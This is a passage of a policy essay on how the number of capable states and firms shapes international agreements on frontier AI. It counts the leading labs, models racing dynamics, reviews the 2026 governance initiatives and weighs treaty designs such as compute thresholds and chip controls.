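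The result also depends on who counts as capable. In space, the number of countries that have operated a satellite has grown from six to more than eighty, which would support the view that growing numbers explain the slowdown. Counting only the states responsible for four-fifths of launches would weaken that view, since there were two in the 1960s and there are two now.

The most serious problem with this comparison is that it includes only regimes that were formed. *International Nonregimes* (Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, 2006) argues that scholars study the agreements states reach and ignore the subjects on which they reach none, which can bias conclusions about what makes agreement possible. If large numbers mostly work by preventing regimes from forming, a table of the five that did form will miss the effect. The paper calls the missing cases "nonregimes" and suggests including only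 those where some theory would predict an agreement, which rules out subjects like street litter. States never began negotiations on some of these subjects, such as coral reefs, while on others, such as a binding forest treaty, they negotiated for a decade or more without agreeing.

Examples from 2006 give a mixed answer. Many countries and firms make small arms, which had no control treaty at the time, and this fits the claim that agreement gets harder as numbers grow. But tactical nuclear weapons had no treaty either, and only a few states have them. On forests, Hale and colleagues blame the lack of global rules on relatively small tropical countries such as Malaysia, whose forests gave them the power to block agreement. Few states could put weapons in orbit in 2008, when Russia and China proposed a treaty against it, and no such treaty has been adopted.

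Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, may be the next addition to the list. Governments set up an expert group on them in 2016, but Deen (2026) reported in November, in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the effort had stalled. Since 2016, the technology has spread and relations between the major powers have worsened, so either could explain the failure. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing many failures with the successes, counting the capable actors the same way in each case.

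## How many states and firms can build frontier AI

In late 2026 three American firms compete at the frontier of AI, and between six and twelve others, all American or Chinese, are within about a year of them. So only two states host firms that close to the frontier, compared with the three that had launched a satellite when the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature. These counts depend on how one measures the gap between models and how large a gap one allows.

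### Three counts

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release on 9 November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record was 169, which Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared in October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 at that time (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in an earlier issue). *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three firms.

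The next group is harder to count. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can download. For each one, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a different index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese firm Z.ai, was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tests.

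The evidence for three more firms is older. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI (2026) lists scores from March 2026 based on people's votes between models. xAI came second, just behind Anthropic, and Alibaba and DeepSeek came fifth and sixth. The three firms are probably also within a year of the frontier, unless they have fallen well back since then. Gul names many other model makers, including Meta, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, and some of them may qualify too.

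| Definition | Count, late 2026 | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with a model at the leading edge | 3 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Firms within about a year of it, including those three | At least 9, perhaps 15 | Also Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Moonshot, xAI, Z.ai |
| States that host a firm at the leading edge | 1 | United States |
| States that host a firm in either group | 2 | China, United States |

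Little separates the two groups of firms. Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the index Raschka used. The two indexes may not agree, but if Google counts as being at the leading edge, there is some reason to count Moonshot too, which would add China to the third row.

States are easier to count than firms, because the leaders on these measures are all American or Chinese. Britain has some claim to a share of Google's capability, since Google's AI laboratory has its headquarters in London. Firms elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, also train large models.

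### The gap between American and Chinese models

Estimates of China's AI gap with the US are given either as a percentage or in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

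Percentage gaps between scores are hard to interpret because they depend on where the scale starts. Gemini 4 Argon's score of 166 is 4.6 per cent below Fable 5.2's 174. If Epoch added 100 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 2.9 per cent.

Measuring a follower's lag in months is more useful, but it requires a rule for converting scores into time, because new models appear every few weeks or months and rarely have equal scores. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one can compare a follower with the leading model that scores just above it, the one that scores just below it, or a smooth trend, and that each comparison gives a different answer.

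The lag between open-weight and closed models also depends on how fast the leaders improve. Epoch AI estimated that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the average gap of 8 points in 2026 would be almost seven months, but Epoch AI gives it as four. The leaders have probably sped up, since the top score rose from 152 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 174 in November 2026. That is about two points a month, and at that rate 8 points take four months.

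The gap also varies by task. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the best American models in one ranking of website coding (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). But British and American government testers found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A range of three to eight months fits most of this evidence. The true gap may be larger because, as Raschka notes, firms may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

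### What keeps the number low

Cost is the most obvious barrier to building frontier AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This spending covers running models for customers as well as training them. A firm needs about $38 billion up front for its own one-gigawatt data centre (Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*).

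The chips for frontier AI come from a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, Google designs its own with Broadcom, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced ones. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

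Governments can use this concentration to limit the number of capable actors. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a new rule as American AI firms tightened access to their models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects that to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). As with nuclear exports, the rules partly determine how many capable actors there are. But controls also encourage substitutes. Gul reports that the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and that the model quickly became one of the three leading models on a large online marketplace.

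Skilled staff seem to be a weaker barrier than chips or money. Few people have trained a model at the largest scale, and many of them work for the leading firms. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project and Z.ai out of a university, so strong teams can form outside those firms.

### What raises it

A firm can download a model with published weights, run it and train it further without paying for the original training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open.

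Firms can also copy a closed model by *distillation*, or training a model on another model's outputs. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated methods of distilling American models (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese firms can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they derive from American models and smuggled chips. If much of their capability is derived, Chinese firms would slow down when the leading American firms did, and fewer than nine firms could advance the frontier alone.

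Training a model to a given level of performance also gets cheaper as methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed had halved about every eight months.

The price of using a capability has fallen faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $7.70 in a year and 59 cents in two. Epoch's own example fell faster than that, with the cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75 per cent accuracy dropping from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (Cottier et al., 2025) found that the price of using models of a given standard may be falling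 between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the standard.

These are the costs of running existing models. Building new ones is getting more expensive, since Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. Running the newest models also costs 3 to 18 times as much each year as the year before, according to *The Price of Progress*. A small company that can use last year's best capability for almost nothing therefore still has no prospect of building a frontier model.

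In tests by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. A rule on building the most capable models could apply to a few firms, but a rule on this kind of misuse would have to cover anyone who can download the model's weights. Similarly, a gradual cut in CFC-11 concerned a few large producers, while a complete ban concerned every small factory.

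### Fixed and relative compute thresholds

Laws often identify frontier models by training compute, the number of operations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10²⁶.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models such thresholds would cover. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ operations and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with more new ones each year than the year before. A relative threshold, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would cover about 14 to 16 models each year. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that there would be about ten models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. These forecasts count models,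 and one firm may train several.

To see why the two kinds of threshold behave so differently, suppose the leading firm uses 10²⁶ operations this year, each firm uses half as much as the one ranked above it, and every firm's use grows fivefold a year.

| Year | Leader's training compute | Firms above a fixed 10²⁶ | Firms above a tenth of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 | 4 |
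| 2 | 25 × 10²⁶ | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 125 × 10²⁶ | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 625 × 10²⁶ | 10 | 4 |

The fixed threshold covers more firms over time because their compute grows past it. The relative threshold rises with the leader's compute, so it would cover more firms only if followers closed the gap. By year 4, a firm could use 60 times as much compute as the leader did in year 0 and still fall below the relative threshold. If regulators worried about what the year 0 model could do, the relative threshold would stop covering models with the same abilities just as they became common. Neither threshold deals well with distillation, which can produce a strong model with little training compute.

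### The race model

The number of firms affects whom a rule must reach, and it may also affect how carefully firms behave without one. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, studies the second effect using a game whose main rules also appear in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, while a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is their *enmity*. If *e* is 1, a team thinks another team's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

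The equilibrium depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, even its own, every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*ne*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*ne* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up.

In each case safety cannot exceed 1. The last formula follows from the runner-up's choice. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, and its payoff would be roughly that amount. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It gives up as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *Δ*, which means *s* can be at most *Δ*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

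The table applies these formulas to capabilities between 0 and 1, averaged over all possible draws.

| What teams know | Enmity | Disaster, 2 teams | Disaster, 3 teams | Disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Own capability | 0.1 | 39% | 38% | 40% |
| All capabilities | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
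| All capabilities | 0.1 | 10% | 14% | 22% |

With high enmity, adding a team always raises the average danger, because each team is less likely to win if it is careful. With low enmity, the effect can vanish or reverse. If teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability, they take no risks until there are more than ten of them. If each knows its own capability, a third team makes disaster slightly less likely, because the best of three teams tends to be stronger than the best of two and can be more cautious. With five teams, competition outweighs that advantage.

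When all capabilities are known, only those of the top two teams affect the risk. Suppose these teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 1. A newcomer at 0.4 doesn't change the risk, but one at 0.8 cuts the lead to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster from 70 to 90 per cent. If frontier AI works like this, a tenth firm a year behind the leaders adds little danger by racing, while a firm that closes a gap of a few months with the leader adds a lot.

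The model leaves out much that matters, including repeated choices, negotiation and the option to stop. A later paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), lets players delay but finds that they race no matter how large the potential disaster is. Everyone shares the loss, so a player that waits gives up the prize without escaping the danger.

### An experiment with racing players

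Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like this. They paired volunteers online, each playing a company, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also paid more in every round. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units.

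Choosing Unsafe carried a private risk, because the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds under the 90 per cent maximum would face a 45 per cent risk.

Neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions held up. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum of 90 per cent as with one of 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They chose Unsafe more often when the maximum was only 10 per cent, a condition the researchers added later.

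The other findings come from unplanned analyses. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. For players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step a player was behind, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead chose it again slightly more often.

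The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that recklessness spreads between rivals than it is for the claim in the paper's title. An important difference from the race model is that a setback hurt only the player who caused it. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether a third would have made them more careless.

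## What the record implies for a frontier AI agreement

Every firm known to be within about a year of the AI frontier is American or Chinese, so a deal between the two governments could in principle cover all of them. In 2026 neither government signed the statements containing specific demands on AI developers, and the one new arrangement that includes both countries sets no limits.

### Who has signed what

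In November 2023 more than 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, but they took on no duties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the signatories acknowledged risks from misuse of advanced AI and from models that pursue unintended aims, and agreed that such risks call for international cooperation. According to *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), the summits had replaced "safety" with "action" in their name by 2025, and many people at that year's meeting thought it resembled a trade show.

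China has since created an organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, but not the United States (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). China says the body will promote international cooperation and global governance, which is compatible with almost any policy on frontier models.

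*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Twenty countries and the European Commission backed the call on 21 September 2026, and a 21st country had joined a day later. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026), so the call asks the most of firms whose governments have not endorsed it.

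That same week Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their economic officials had already discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments published almost the same wording, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the term AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The next exchange was due in November. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said at the summit that it must develop under human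 control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

The Paris Call of 9 November is unusual because firms signed it alongside governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten firms and four civil-society bodies. By the next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine firms, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The signatories include Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the three firms at the leading edge, but not the US government, Google, Meta or the Chinese firms.

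The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to keep the means to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text contains no deadlines.

Two further proposals are still only plans to negotiate. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks, and will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek one. Britain and Norway have also agreed to work more closely on subjects including international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of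 intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A UN scientific panel on AI, which states agreed to create in 2024, met for the first time in July 2026.

| Initiative | Signatories | United States | China | Leading firms |
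|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | More than 20 states | Yes | Yes | None |
| Shanghai organisation, July 2026 | 29 states | No | Yes | None |
| Call for control, September 2026 | 21 states and the European Commission | No | No | None |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | 2 states | Yes | Yes | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 states and 9 firms | No | No | Anthropic, OpenAI |

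Chesterman describes a similar pattern in the talks on autonomous weapons, where states that could deploy them were generally less willing than other states to accept even non-binding commitments. The table fits that pattern for states, but not for firms.

### The critical group and the starting condition

Which countries must take part depends on the rule, as it did for CFCs. A limit on the largest training runs would need the United States and China, plus the few places that make advanced chips. A rule against misusing models that anyone can download would probably need nearly every government.

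The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. A treaty limiting AI training could set a similar threshold based on computing power. Nobody publishes each state's share of training compute, but estimates of AI computing capacity since 2022 put the United States at 72 per cent, China at about 10 per cent and everyone else at about 18 per cent.

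With those shares, a treaty using the Montreal threshold could take effect without China, because the United States alone exceeds two-thirds. The threshold would have to be above 90 per cent to make China's ratification necessary, because all the other states, including the United States, have 90 per cent between them. But China and the United States together have only 82 per cent, so several other states would also have to ratify, and a group of them could keep the treaty from taking effect.

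Naming the two states and requiring a modest number of other ratifications would be simpler, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty required three named states and 40 more. Each named state gets a veto over entry into force, and the 1996 test-ban treaty is still not in force because it names 44. Vetoes for only two states would do little harm, since a limit on frontier training would achieve very little if either stayed out.

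A compute share would still be useful for other purposes, such as deciding who pays. Drafters would then need a fixed base year, such as the Montreal Protocol's 1986, and a rule for counting data centres that an American company owns in another country.

### Changing the limit without a new treaty

Any treaty limit on training compute would soon be out of date, so the parties need something like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, which bind all parties without ratification. If votes on such changes were weighted by compute alone, the United States would hold 72 per cent of them. It could pass any change that needed no more than that share and block any that needed more than 28 per cent, so China would have no reason to join.

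A frontier AI agreement would be easier to amend under a double majority than if every member had a veto. The parties could require the consent of the United States, China and most other members, a rule similar to the seabed council's voting by chambers. If the two powers were each 95 per cent likely to agree to a change, both would agree about 90 per cent of the time. If 33 states each had a veto and the same likelihood of agreeing, all of them would agree about 18 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that states decide independently, which is unrealistic.

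The power to adjust the agreement should also be narrow. Reagan's objection to the seabed treaty suggests the United States will not accept open-ended changes without the Senate's consent. A vote that can change one number, within a range written into the treaty, would be easier to accept than one that can add new duties.

The drafters must then decide whether the limit lapses or continues if a vote fails. If it lapses, a state that wants to race needs only to block renewal, whereas if it continues, a state that wants to keep it needs only to block relaxation. Each side will fight for the default it expects to favor it, so this clause may well be among the hardest to negotiate.

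### A suppliers' group for chips

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material, because they are physical and few firms make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the two supply chains. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have one to three. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states with certified rules on frontier AI could import the best chips. Suppliers would first give each chip an identity number and enter it in a registry. Auditors would later check random samples of chips, and eventually the chips would have built-in security features.

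The Soviet Union attended the London nuclear suppliers' meetings from the beginning and wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as much as the United States did. China, by contrast, is the main target of today's chip controls. A suppliers' group that excludes China can slow it down, but also gives it a reason to build its own supply, and models have already been trained on Chinese chips. If the United States wants China to accept a limit on training, looser chip controls are one of the few things it can offer in return, but loosening them would mean giving up a means of enforcement.

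Decision rules also matter, because under consensus a single member can block changes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 members, decides by consensus. So does the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Wasil and colleagues describe how other Wassenaar members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. A chip group could avoid this problem by staying very small or by voting.

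Supplier controls are also easy to undo when they depend on one government. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended American export controls to the weights of some advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on advanced chips, as Chesterman recounts.

### What outsiders get and how firms come under the rules

Most states cannot train a frontier model, so a limit on training would cost them nothing directly. They could still undermine it by hosting data centres for firms that want to escape it. The states worth winning over early are those with cheap power, capital and access to chips. (The United Arab Emirates, one of the likelier hosts, signed the September call.)

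India and China joined the Montreal Protocol after its members offered them money, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with nuclear power. The AI equivalents would be access to chips, use of the best models at low cost and help with testing them. Both the IAEA and the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons provide such benefits, and Wasil and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI. But chips supplied to hospitals can also train models, a risk the ozone fund did not face because money for refrigerator factories did not help anyone make CFCs. Selling access to computing instead of chips would reduce that risk but leave poorer states dependent on the seller.

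Firms are easier to reach through a licence than through a treaty. Chesterman notes that in the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed to follow international law when regulating digital technology, but only "called on" companies to respect it. A frontier treaty could instead oblige each state to license training above a set size. Belfield's version requires a firm to notify its government before a large training run, and later to submit a risk assessment and accept audits of its data centres. A firm that refused could not buy enough chips. Two governments could apply these rules to every firm near the frontier.

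The Paris Call shows that firms will also make promises directly, including on training and internal use, which most laws cover poorly. But Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Google, which made no promises in Paris. Voluntary promises by two of three rivals may not last if the third gains by staying out, as the race model would predict. That gives the two signatories a reason to want a licence that applies to all three, much as DuPont came to want international limits on CFCs.

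### Two years of ratification

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly 100-fold in two years. Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tests. At that rate, by the time a treaty that took two years to ratify entered into force, models would handle tasks of about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work.

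| Procedure | Time taken | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment of 1990 | 8 months | 5-fold |
| Shortest tacit acceptance for ship safety rules | 12 months | 10-fold |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, signature to entry into force | 20 months | 47-fold |
| Two-year ratification | 24 months | 100-fold |
| Kigali amendment, adoption to entry into force | 27 months | 180-fold |

If the doubling time were twice as long, task length would grow 10-fold in two years instead of 100-fold. The trend may also change, and METR warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Even 10-fold growth would be far more than negotiators had to deal with for CFCs or warheads.

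A limit written as a number of operations would loosen between signing and the treaty taking effect. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would then allow models that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ when the states signed. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to cut the limit by seven-eighths before the treaty started.

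States can shorten the wait for ratification by applying a treaty provisionally from signature, as most supporters of the 1994 seabed agreement did. The two main governments can also start with matching executive commitments, which need no ratification, and conclude the treaty later, though either government could drop its commitments as easily as it made them. However, agreeing on the text may take longer than ratifying it. Most of the earlier treaties took about three years or more to negotiate.

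### What existing proposals assume about numbers

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how states that have agreed to limit training compute would later relax that limit. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign, that the United States leads China by about seven months, and that a few outsiders have much less capability but enough to matter. No signatory can switch off another's data centres, so signatories would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

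Under Finke's plan, the agreement lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for raising the limit. These conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and wider social upheaval. If the parties cannot agree on them, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke considered several other triggers, including a fixed date, a period without serious incidents and the creation of a single global AI project. Each had a weakness. For example, firms could spend the last years before a fixed date preparing to expand, and someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an incident on purpose. Finke also surveyed comparable treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified what would count as success and end the treaty.

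Whether the agreement needs an exit clause depends on how many outsiders could catch up. Finke would leave the clause out if none could. Otherwise, Finke lets a state leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, and gives the example of an outsider that has just bought enough chips to match the treaty's limit. The fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, so the notice period should give signatories time to respond. But on METR's trend, the length of tasks AI can complete roughly doubles in four months, so even this short notice is long relative to the pace of AI progress.

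Finke's plan would require all 33 signatories to accept the new conditions, though Finke suggests as a variation that the agreement of a chosen subset could be enough. The record of the five regimes favours the variation. The limits in Finke's plan end by default, so if all must agree, a single dissatisfied government could end them by refusing every set of conditions.

Finke borrows the compute limit from a 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than people before it is safe to do so. The draft relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, with inspectors who track chips and check their use, and it restricts some research. The coalition would relax the limits once experts agreed that methods for controlling such systems worked, once strong safeguards against misuse and proliferation existed, and once a cautious,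 globally monitored project had taken over development. The draft needs few states at first but a great many later, because tracking chips works badly if many chips are in countries outside the coalition.

The proposals modelled on nuclear institutions depend most on frontier development being concentrated in a few firms. Belfield's international AI agency would certify national regulators instead of inspecting every firm, and in 2024 Belfield expected that international rules could focus on 5 to 10 companies. At least nine firms, and perhaps 15, are now within a year of the frontier. Belfield accepted that the plan would lose much of its appeal if better methods let firms reach the frontier with less compute. That has happened to a degree, since distillation lets a firm get near the frontier with less compute, but none of the followers has overtaken the three leaders.

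Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed an "NPT+" in 2024. As Hatz describes it in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a limited number of states would have the most advanced AI, under common norms of use, and would share the benefits with the rest. This resembles the 1968 bargain, so it would probably meet the same complaint from states like India that membership had closed just before they could join.

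### Whether nuclear history is a good guide

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Private firms lead AI research, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. AI also changes faster than institutions can respond, and no event has created agreement on the danger as the bombing of Hiroshima did.

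Hatz replies that many of these studies do not need the two technologies to be alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, others look for mistakes to avoid, and others use the ambition of the 1946 plans to argue that similarly bold ideas should be considered. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but a weaker defence of using it to predict whether a treaty would work. As Hatz notes, we cannot see what would have happened otherwise, and the nuclear case is a single example.

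The other four regimes help a little, because some of them share features with AI that nuclear technology lacks. Firms led the production of CFCs, and nobody can compel the owners of internet software to change. But none of the five regimes combines private leadership, rapid change and a possible military advantage.

### Objections and replies

Rabitz's warning about early agreements applies to AI with some force. Negotiators might choose a poor measure of danger, possibly training compute, and then find that firms, regulators and inspectors had organised themselves around it. Within three years, parties to the Montreal Protocol had replaced its 50 per cent cut with a phase-out, while the Outer Space Treaty's general wording has stood for almost sixty. The Montreal Protocol came with regular meetings and a quick way to change its numbers, which the Outer Space Treaty lacks. Chesterman adds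 that human rights law also began with wide but shallow commitments. Deepening them took decades, however, and a shallow start on AI is a better choice only if the first text includes the means of deepening it.

Many governments would also see a deal between Washington and Beijing as directed against them. Chesterman reports a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the main international AI initiatives, and that about a hundred states had joined none. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not think any plan fair if it locks in one country's lead.

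The two powers could answer part of this complaint by writing the core rules together and then opening the treaty to other states, offering them real benefits and some seats on its governing body. The IAEA's board is one model. It reserves 13 of its 35 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and fills the rest by election. But the United States and the Soviet Union did much the same with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and resentment over its unequal bargain remains after more than fifty years. Having two powers write the rules is faster, but it may make the treaty less legitimate in a way that later concessions can only partly repair.

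Software presents a different problem, because anyone can copy a trained model and inspectors cannot count the copies. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, admit that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of a model's weights has no nuclear parallel. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful in his 2023 study of nuclear inspections, arguing that inspectors could make the problem manageable if they concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods in time.

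Chip controls can limit who trains the next model, but they don't affect models that people have already downloaded. At most, an agreement on training could slow the arrival of new dangers and give governments time to prepare for those that have already spread.

### Rivalry and the case for waiting

If rivalry matters more than numbers, having only two capable states may not make an agreement much easier to reach. The five regimes largely support this objection. The Baruch Plan failed with one nuclear state and the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded with five, because the treaty required less of the United States and the Soviet Union. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each of the two could destroy the other, and they doubt that a similar basis for an AI agreement exists yet.

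A limit on training raises the same difficulty. An equal limit would let China catch up, so the United States might refuse it. A limit that preserved the American lead would remind China of the 1946 Baruch Plan. A gap of three to eight months is much smaller than the four years between the first American and Soviet bomb tests, and small enough that each side might give up a little.

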